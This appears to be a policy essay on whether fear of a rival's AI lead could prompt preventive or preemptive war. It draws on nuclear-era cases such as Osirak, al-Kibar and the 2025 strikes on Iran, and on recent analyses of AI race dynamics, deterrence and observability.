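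Moral objections and doubts about whether a war would work both had some influence on these decisions. NSC 68, a national strategy review completed in April 1950, judged that an atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. By the time the American arsenal was large enough for a more decisive attack, the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Trachtenberg argues that the changing military balance still affected policy, because American leaders became more willing to risk escalation once rearmament had restored their advantage.

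**The United States and China, 1963–64.** President Kennedy believed that a nuclear-armed China would be exceptionally dangerous, partly because of its government's ideological fervour. His officials considered several ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including, by Fuhrmann's account, using tactical nuclear weapons and infiltrating saboteurs from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the deliberations from declassified files in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

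The case for attacking weakened further under President Johnson. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the military balance, that China would probably use it cautiously, and that an attack would do the United States serious political damage and only delay China's program. American analysts also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. A strike on the facilities they thought most important might therefore not have prevented the test. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they left open the possibility of acting if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its bomb in October. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing to seek better relations.

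In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed over an island in the Ussuri river in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. The American response was discouraging, and the Soviet Union and China opened talks that autumn. Fuhrmann cites the Soviet deliberations as evidence that governments do consider preventive strikes on states that have or may have nuclear weapons. Waltz, a leading advocate of the view that nuclear weapons keep the peace, found such strikes "hard to imagine".

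### What attacks on weaker states achieved

Since 1945, the states that carried out preventive attacks have chosen much weaker opponents. The results of those attacks are the best evidence of how much time a preventive attack gains.

#### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried covert methods first. Its agents damaged the reactor's core at a French factory in April 1979 and may have murdered several engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, which had not yet begun to operate, in a raid that lasted less than two minutes.

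The Israeli government claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade. As an article from USC Dornsife recalls, many Western officials who had condemned the raid later came to see it as a success. The usual argument is that Iraq would otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disputes this on technical grounds. A bomb of the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of what the reactor could produce varied widely:

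| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Of these four governments, the one that attacked had the highest estimate. All the figures also assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq from making plutonium, which Reiter thinks very unlikely. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit as often as every two weeks. Producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods and far more fuel than ordinary research. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

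The raid led Iraq to expand its nuclear weapons effort. In September 1981 Saddam released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor, while its scientists pursued uranium enrichment elsewhere. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the official American investigation of Iraq's weapons, which also found that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq into secret enrichment.

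Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer goes further in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), arguing that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and only wanted to keep the option open, and that the attack led it to start a programme. She also accepts that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered a weapon in 1979, but part of his evidence comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability other defectors and inspectors have questioned.

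The analyst Jeremy Tamsett makes the strongest case for the Osirak raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for enrichment, and that Iraq then spent heavily on methods that gave it constant trouble and still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not yet worked out how to design a weapon, so Iraq would have had no bomb by then anyway. He adds that enrichment was beginning to succeed, and that by one estimate Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 if not for the Gulf War. The raid probably made each step toward a bomb harder but also greatly increased the number of people working on one. Whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner without the raid depends on what Saddam would have done with an inspected reactor, and no document settles that.

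#### Syria, 2007

The attack on Syria has a better claim to success. Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and it was not yet operating. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush expected no military difficulty but feared a severe political reaction to bombing a sovereign country without warning or publicly justifying it. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own in September 2007. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few governments condemned Israel.

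Syria did not rebuild the reactor after the Israeli raid. It had depended on foreign help and had put the essential equipment in one place. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating. Syria had also kept the reactor secret, which made it hard to protest loudly about the loss.

#### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. The United States invaded in March 2003. Investigators later established that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The public case for the invasion had relied on the false estimate. Debs and Monteiro treat the war as a response to uncertainty, while others stress the Bush administration's wider ambitions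 in the region.

The error was partly a legacy of earlier attacks. After the 1981 strike, Iraq hid its nuclear work so well that the United States did not know of several facilities and failed to bomb them in the 1991 Gulf War. When inspectors later uncovered the full programme, Western analysts learned that a lack of evidence did not mean that Iraq had nothing to hide. They still reasoned this way in 2002, when Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme to hide. IAEA inspectors reported shortly before the invasion that they had found no sign of a revived programme, but the United States went ahead.

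#### Iran, 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged that an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied, since neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones and had enough trained people to rebuild. In 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory directly for the first time. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, scientists and commanders. Nine days later American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Israeli decision fits the pattern Fuhrmann and Kreps had found, but the American one fits less well unless decades of smaller clashes count as violent conflict.

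Officials soon disagreed about the delay. A preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July a Pentagon spokesman estimated that the programme as a whole had been set back one to two years. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought Iran could begin enriching uranium again within months.

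These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industrial enrichment plant takes much longer than running a few hundred centrifuges in a hidden workshop. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where this material was. As in Iraq after 1981, the attackers destroyed buildings and made what remained harder to monitor. Whatever time they gained did not settle the dispute, and new strikes on Iran followed on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign.

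### What separated attack from restraint

Leaders feared a rival's growing power in nearly all these cases, including those in which they did not attack. That fear therefore explains why leaders discussed an attack better than why some ordered one.

The target's ability to hit back is one plausible difference. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona and missed. The United States decided against bombing North Korea and China partly because it expected high military costs. This appears to contradict the statistical finding that retaliation does not deter, but both could be true if costs matter mostly when a government already seriously considering an attack decides whether to order it. The data also cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show how much a nuclear arsenal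 deters.

The chance of success also influenced these decisions. Israel could stop the Iraqi and Syrian reactor projects by destroying a single site in each country, whereas American officials in 1964 could not be sure they had found the plants that mattered. The likely political backlash seems to have deterred some governments more than others. Indian officials feared international condemnation if they bombed Kahuta, and Bush declined to attack the Syrian reactor for similar reasons, but Olmert attacked it. Israel had fought Iraq and Syria in several wars and saw a nuclear weapon in either country's hands as a threat to its existence.

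Germany and Japan are exceptions to this pattern, because they attacked opponents that could do them enormous harm. Both governments believed that waiting would ruin them anyway, and both had a plan they thought would succeed if they moved quickly. But neither faced nuclear weapons. If Tojo had expected Tokyo to be in ruins within hours of Pearl Harbor, war would have looked much worse to him compared with slow decline.

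The evidence that nuclear-armed rivals do not attack each other's programmes is thin. Fuhrmann names three cases in which a government considered such an attack in peacetime and did not carry it out: the United States against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and Libya against Israel in 1981. If each was an independent decision with the same chance of ending in an attack, then even with a 63 per cent chance, all three governments would have held back about one time in twenty. Three cases of restraint are therefore compatible with both a very low risk and a high one. The record of actual attacks is also a weak guide, because Israel carried out most of the peacetime ones. It may reflect Israel's history and doctrine more than how states in general behave.

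AI also differs from the weapons in these cases. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Yet they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state that believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces may feel compelled to strike first. Nuclear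 weapons would then restrain it less than they restrained Moscow in 1969.

Rendall and colleagues also describe a less direct path to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China. Competition over AI could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. That would resemble July 1914 more than Osirak. A government that had never decided on a preventive attack would take greater risks in a dispute over something else because it expected its position to weaken.

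## How large, lasting and visible an AI lead would be

A government that fears losing an AI race must judge how much power its rival would gain, how long the rival would stay ahead, and how much of this it can find out in time. Japanese planners in 1941 could estimate how far their navy would fall behind the American one, but a government in an AI race has no such figure. It has little reason to attack over a large lead that will vanish within a year. If it cannot see its rival's progress, it may attack to prevent a breakthrough that would not have happened.

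### From faster research to a decisive advantage

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, designing experiments and studying the results. If AI could do this work equally well, a company could use thousands of copies of its best model to develop the next one. Each model would be a better researcher than the last, so progress might speed up until the company reached superintelligence while its rivals were still far behind. Its government could then use the superintelligence to design weapons, break into foreign networks and locate hidden forces before anyone caught up.

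Whether research speeds up like this depends on how quickly it gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that each doubling of its capability also doubles the research effort, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. The times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would take only four years in total. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. A real company would also run short of chips, because better software doesn't add factories to make them, and many experiments take time regardless of the researcher's ability.

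*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would follow if superintelligence brought a decisive advantage. It takes that claim, without defending it, from Americans who want their country to win the race. One is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects the owners of superintelligence to dominate everyone else completely. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has called on democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. Katzke and Futerman write that for the claim to hold, military capability would have to leap ahead very quickly, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. If it improved gradually, other countries could keep up by building their own systems, and those falling behind would see that they were losing and could intervene. Superintelligence would also have to stop nuclear-armed states from retaliating.

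An American who believes all this should expect leaders in Beijing and Moscow to believe it too. They would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their countries' survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, gambling that Washington would also want to avoid all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive. The belief that justifies racing also gives the side that is behind a reason to strike, and an American government watching a Chinese project would have the same reason.

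Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without seriously risking attack. Its rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think this is nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be very close and neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. A state that slowed down too little might lose control of its superintelligence. That would endanger its rivals as well, so they would have some reason to attack the project even if they trusted the government behind it.

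This argument is about consistency, and it does not show that superintelligence is possible or that any government expects it. It also assumes that the trailing state thinks an attack would work. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similarly bleak result with a formal model of the United States and China. In its simplest version, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. Much of this follows from modeling the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side always does better by cheating. Katzke and Futerman instead think each country would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to show restraint too.

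### Why nuclear forces would still protect the loser

James Fearon, in a 2025 essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes that superintelligence could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. He argues that nuclear weapons mattered more because they let a state devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than because of their destructive power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to overthrow North Korea's government or even stop its weapons programme. By the same logic, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

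To change this, the state ahead would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against those that survived, and Fearon expects neither.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same time. If a country had 200 such targets and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 13 per cent. Even if better AI raised the figure for each target to 99.9 per cent, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived. These calculations assume that failures are independent, but in a real attack a single software fault could leave dozens of weapons intact.

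The attacker also could not learn these percentages by practice. AI can master a game such as chess because it can play millions of times and see who won, but nobody can rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make the estimate harder at low cost by deploying decoys or moving its weapons at random. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon cites, argues that it may be impossible for any computer to pick out the real weapons by combining signals from many sensors.

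Fearon argues that a cyber-attack on the networks that carry nuclear orders would do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before repairs were complete. The defender could also disconnect its systems more thoroughly from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can give a defence many more objects to track. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send unmanned submarines to its ports. Concern about American missile defences appears to be one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

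Fearon admits that none of this would help against an AI that could control people's minds. He objects that if AI can be assumed to have any power imaginable, no defence or other policy makes sense. That is fair, but some of his countermeasures would take years to deploy, and a rapidly improving AI might weaken existing nuclear forces before then. He accepts that states might then race to restore their ability to retaliate, and that leaders in a crisis might fear a first strike more than before. He also assumes that nuclear forces are well prepared, so his argument is weaker for a country that has few warheads or keeps most of them in known places.

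The two sides would also judge the odds of a successful strike by different standards. A 20 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's weapons is far too low for a government to risk its own cities, but the rival might find the same 20 per cent intolerable. Fearon's argument therefore helps explain why the state ahead would not launch a disarming strike, but it is less reassuring for the state behind.

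### What a lead could win without conquest

A state that is safe from invasion can still lose a great deal in later bargaining over trade, alliances or a disputed island. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. Between nuclear powers, conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one when its own survival is at stake, but it would find that much harder over tariffs or fishing grounds, because nobody would believe it would risk its cities for them.

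The leading state could use its advantage in lesser disputes. Fearon expects the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, as he thinks drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. A country whose AI could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications might gain a large but temporary advantage. Fearon still guesses that AI will help defenders more, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons would make them easier to find and hit.

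Suppose that a government values its country's survival and independence at 80 units and everything else it disputes with its rival at 20. It can make an attack that is certain to stop the rival's AI programme but may start a nuclear war, which would destroy all 100. If it would also lose everything by waiting, the attack looks worthwhile at any risk of nuclear war below 100 per cent. If its nuclear forces keep the 80 units safe, it can lose at most 20 by waiting, and the attack is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below 20 per cent. Fearon's argument, if leaders accept it, removes the case for running a high risk of nuclear war, but it does much less to discourage a cyber operation that seems to carry a risk of one in a thousand.

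A lead in AI might not yield even the 20 units. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, warns that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country that built it would have to use it for specific valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means. It might gain from economic growth, new military capabilities or influence over what people abroad read and believe, but each could prove hard to achieve. Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

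Influence over information may be the hardest of these gains for a rival to ignore. Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to spread distrust than to persuade a whole population of one view. Distrust alone could alarm an authoritarian government, which may fear unrest at home more than invasion. If such a government counted its hold on power among its vital interests, more than 20 units would be at risk. Its nuclear weapons would be a poor defence against foreign propaganda.

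### How long a lead would last

Measurements so far suggest that leads are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many AI tests on a single scale, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Those figures compare scores on a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers.

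All these figures are at least nine months old, which is a long time in this field. They cover models that companies have released, and test scores are only a rough guide to what an army or an economy can do with a model. The averages for Chinese and open-weight models come from separate analyses, and many Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between three months and seven means little.

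A lead of a given number of months could be harmless or overwhelming, depending on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every year, a country seven months ahead has AI about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every two months, the same lead makes its AI about 11 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 128 times. The short gaps of recent years are therefore reassuring only if AI does not greatly accelerate AI research.

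Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that acceleration has begun. AI developers say their own models are doing more of the work of writing code and running experiments, but they have also been spending far more on chips, which would have sped up progress anyway. In a trial that METR, a research organisation, ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on average when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Much better tools have since appeared, so the trial is weak evidence of how AI affects programming today, but it is a reason not to rely on developers' impressions. CNAS wrote in August 2026 that AI was progressing at a steady pace, though it cited a survey from April 2025. A better test would be whether a company's progress kept accelerating while its chips and staff stayed the same, but only the companies could find that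 out.

Mueller thinks China might choose to be a "fast follower" and copy an American breakthrough, which would be easier if the American lead were short. The strategy works if putting AI to use takes longer than copying it. Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years after AGI arrives to absorb it. A country seven months behind would miss only a small part of that period, and could make up for it if its factories and public services adopted AI faster.

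China's priorities appear to fit this strategy. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A government with these priorities would have less reason to attack a rival that was about to reach AGI. Chinese leaders could still change their minds if they saw an American model improving itself rapidly.

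A fast follower must also be able to copy the leader. It can learn from published research, hire people who know the methods, train its models on the answers of a rival's public model, or steal the weights. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliable protection against the most skilled state hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their supply of chips. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China has it first.

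A stolen model might soon be out of date if the leader's AI were improving very quickly, unless the follower had enough chips to use it for accelerated research of its own. The leader could also tighten its security until copying became very difficult. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If spies can get in, the follower keeps pace and the leader gains little. Keeping them out gives the follower more reason to attack, and the leader may have made the attack easier by gathering its chips and researchers in a few well-guarded places.

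### What a rival can see

A large AI programme leaves many visible traces. Analysts can use commercial satellite images to watch a data centre being built and estimate its power use from the cooling equipment on the roof. They can check the estimate against planning permits, electricity contracts and company announcements. Brundage notes that a few firms make most of the advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, and that each chip can do only so many calculations per second. Someone who knows where the chips are can therefore roughly estimate the most computing a country could do. Analysts can learn much less from these traces about what happens inside the buildings.

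| What outsiders can observe | What they can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Who is using the chips, and for what |
| Chip factories, sales and shipments | An approximate limit on a country's computing | Smuggled chips and those rented abroad |
| Released models and published test results | What a developer could do when it finished the model | What its unreleased models can do |
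| Research papers, job adverts and staff moves | Which methods interest a company | Which of the secret ones work |

The location of chips can mislead observers about who is using them, because a company may use a data centre in another country. Brundage cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2025 that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases full of hard drives abroad to get round American chip controls. He also does not expect outside signs alone to show whether a data centre is doing military or civilian work.

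Uncertainty about algorithms causes a larger error, since better methods let a company get more from the same chips. Suppose a rival has twice as many chips, and an intelligence service thinks the rival's methods are between half and four times as efficient as its own country's. The rival's advantage could then range from none to a factor of eight. Better satellite images would not narrow that range. A spy inside the company might narrow it, but the government would have to trust one person's account of a result that the company may not fully understand.

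Outsiders also cannot see unreleased models, which matter most to a government worried about sudden acceleration. According to Brundage, companies in about 2023 sometimes held back a finished model for many months, while by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks before release. Competition for customers has thus shortened the time that the best models stay hidden. A company could reverse this by using its best model only for its own research, and a foreign government might not notice for some time.

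Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence project would be very hard to keep secret, while Sarah Kreps writes that AI lacks visible indicators comparable to missile counts. Both can be right, because a rival would probably know that a huge project existed without knowing whether it was five months or five years from success. Katzke and Futerman add that even the project's existence would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or use far fewer chips.

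Governments may not have a clear view of their own AI companies either. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* points out that a state that cannot see clearly into its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that it is holding back. An American president might sincerely deny that a breakthrough was near because the company developing it had not told him.

### Speed and ambiguity

Kreps and Brundage, writing in the same volume, draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close a rival has come. Governments then assume the worst and arm against it, which frightens the rival. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period, as long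 as governments could follow one another's progress through test results, computing use and disclosures about models. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders predict how an adversary would react and so avoid wars that neither side wanted.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. The Cold War rivals had many years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and build contacts between their armed forces. In AI, he writes, the balance could change within weeks or months, and leaders might believe they had to strike before a point of no return. He also argues that racing companies neglect safety and security, citing shorter testing times. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

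They differ partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, so going faster would spare the world a long period of ambiguity and suspicion. Brundage predicts that computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, there will be no such long period to shorten.

Kreps's advice would work only if a faster race did not raise the annual risk of a mistaken attack too much. Suppose that the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk each year that a government attacks by mistake. The total risk is about 33 per cent. If a faster race cut the period to 3 years without changing the annual risk, the total would fall to about 6 per cent. But if haste raised the annual risk to about 13 per cent, the faster race would be just as dangerous as the slow one. Nobody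 has measured either annual risk. Brundage's argument implies that haste would raise it a great deal, and his examples from the AI industry make that plausible but don't show by how much.

Kreps's argument also addresses only one cause of preventive war, misjudgement, and not the commitment problem. An accurate forecast from an AI system might convince a declining state that it had to act at once. Kreps acknowledges another weakness, that a country might gain by hiding its progress while others revealed theirs. She hopes rivals will still take small steps towards openness because they all want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

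RAND's model of mutual restraint gives some support to Brundage. When rivals believe that AGI is near, they have less time to punish cheating, so even good monitoring does less to keep them to an agreement. Openness may therefore become less useful when Kreps's argument most depends on it.

### No agreed moment to act

A nuclear programme has recognisable stages. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and the first test explosion leaves little doubt that it has a bomb. In Bas and Coe's model, a government watching the programme can wait until a late stage before deciding to attack. AI has no agreed stages, and its developers do not even agree on the goal.

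The volume by Kreps and colleagues contains several definitions of AGI. Mueller defines it partly by its ability to improve itself and does not expect it before the 2030s. Kreps stresses reasoning and planning across many fields, while Fearon uses the term for everything from today's models to superintelligence. Brundage avoids relying on the term because it has so many meanings. A government that warned its rival not to build AGI would first have to say which definition it meant.

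A precise definition would not solve the problem, because a model may be better than any human at writing software and still fail at tasks that a junior official finds easy. A government would have to decide which abilities were dangerous. It could instead measure something visible, such as the size of the largest data centre, but better algorithms would steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. It also divides the race into phases, such as one country being on the verge of AGI or possessing it alone, but warns that these may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved.

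An attack would be especially difficult to time. It would fail once the rival had a truly decisive advantage, so the state behind would have to act before then. An attack years earlier would only delay the rival, and it would carry all the risks of conflict over a danger that might never arise. The state behind would therefore want to strike shortly before a threshold that it cannot identify. Since each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last, the state's leaders may never find a moment that seems to justify an attack. They could also panic over an unusual test result or a sudden silence from the rival's leading company.

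RAND has begun to study such decisions with a game called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the game is meant to explore when competitors might use cyber-attacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its lessons from the early plays initial observations and hypotheses.

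Katzke and Futerman report that in another game about an AI race, countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Such results do not give the probability of a real attack, because the players know that the designers built the game around a dangerous race and that nobody they care about will die if they choose badly. Games are more useful for comparison. If the designers tell some groups that their rival is two years from AGI and others that it may be two months away, the difference in how often the groups attack would help show how much the decision depends on a forecast they cannot check.

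## How a rival's cyber capability becomes a reason to strike first

A government may fear that its rival will use AI to attack its networks, a more urgent threat than decline. Models that write good software can also find the flaws that intruders use to enter networks, so a lead in AI may bring a lead in cyber-attack well before it brings faster economic growth. If a government believes its rival is about to use that lead against it, attacking first to prevent this would be preemptive.

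### Reciprocal fear

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, used the example of a burglary to explain the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or even because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

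The amount of suspicion needed to start a war depends on what a first strike would achieve. In the game below, two states each choose whether to wait or strike. The numbers are illustrative and show what the state making the choice would get.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Let q be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is worth 1 − q on average, and striking is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.8 − 0.5q, so waiting is better when q is below 40 per cent. If a first strike would disable nearly everything the rival could use to hit back, raising the 0.8 to 0.95, this limit falls to about 14 per cent.

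Two small suspicions are enough to pass that lower limit. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival has decided to attack, and a 10 per cent chance that a rival with no such plan would attack out of fear. The government then puts the total chance of an attack at 19 per cent, so it should wait if a first strike is worth 0.8 and strike if a first strike is worth 0.95. At 0.95, it would attack a rival that it considered probably peaceful. A peaceful rival that understood this would have good reason to fear an attack.

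Neither state in this game wants war, and unlike the two sides in RAND's prisoner's dilemma, each would wait if it trusted the other to wait. Reiter counts only three preemptive wars since 1816, which suggests that governments rarely distrust each other enough to strike first.

It is less clear whether cyber weapons make striking first more valuable. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists features of cyber conflict that suggest they do: surprise matters more than in other kinds of fighting, warning is difficult, and cyber capabilities are likely to be first-strike weapons. For example, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces relied on. But Ukraine had other means of communication, and within a week it was receiving replacement satellite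 terminals from the American company SpaceX.

Such results are typical, according to Sulmeyer's *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*. He writes that cyber operations have almost always been tactical because attackers could not confidently predict the effects, struggled with complex classification rules and lacked enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. AI could do much of the experts' work, and it might improve predictions if it let attackers rehearse on accurate copies of a target's network, but it would do little about the classification rules.

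A cyber-attack also rarely disarms an opponent, since hackers can work from other people's computers in almost any country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* argues that American cyber operations cannot stop China's hacking campaigns or even reduce them much. A force made up largely of AI agents might be easier to disable, because it would need large numbers of chips, many of them in data centres whose locations the rival knows. A government could then have the same reason to attack those data centres whether it feared decline or an imminent cyber-attack.

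### Access that expires

Access to a rival's network lasts only until someone closes it, whereas an army can store a missile for decades. Intruders often get in through a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. If the maker finds the flaw and issues an update, the intruders may suddenly lose months of work.

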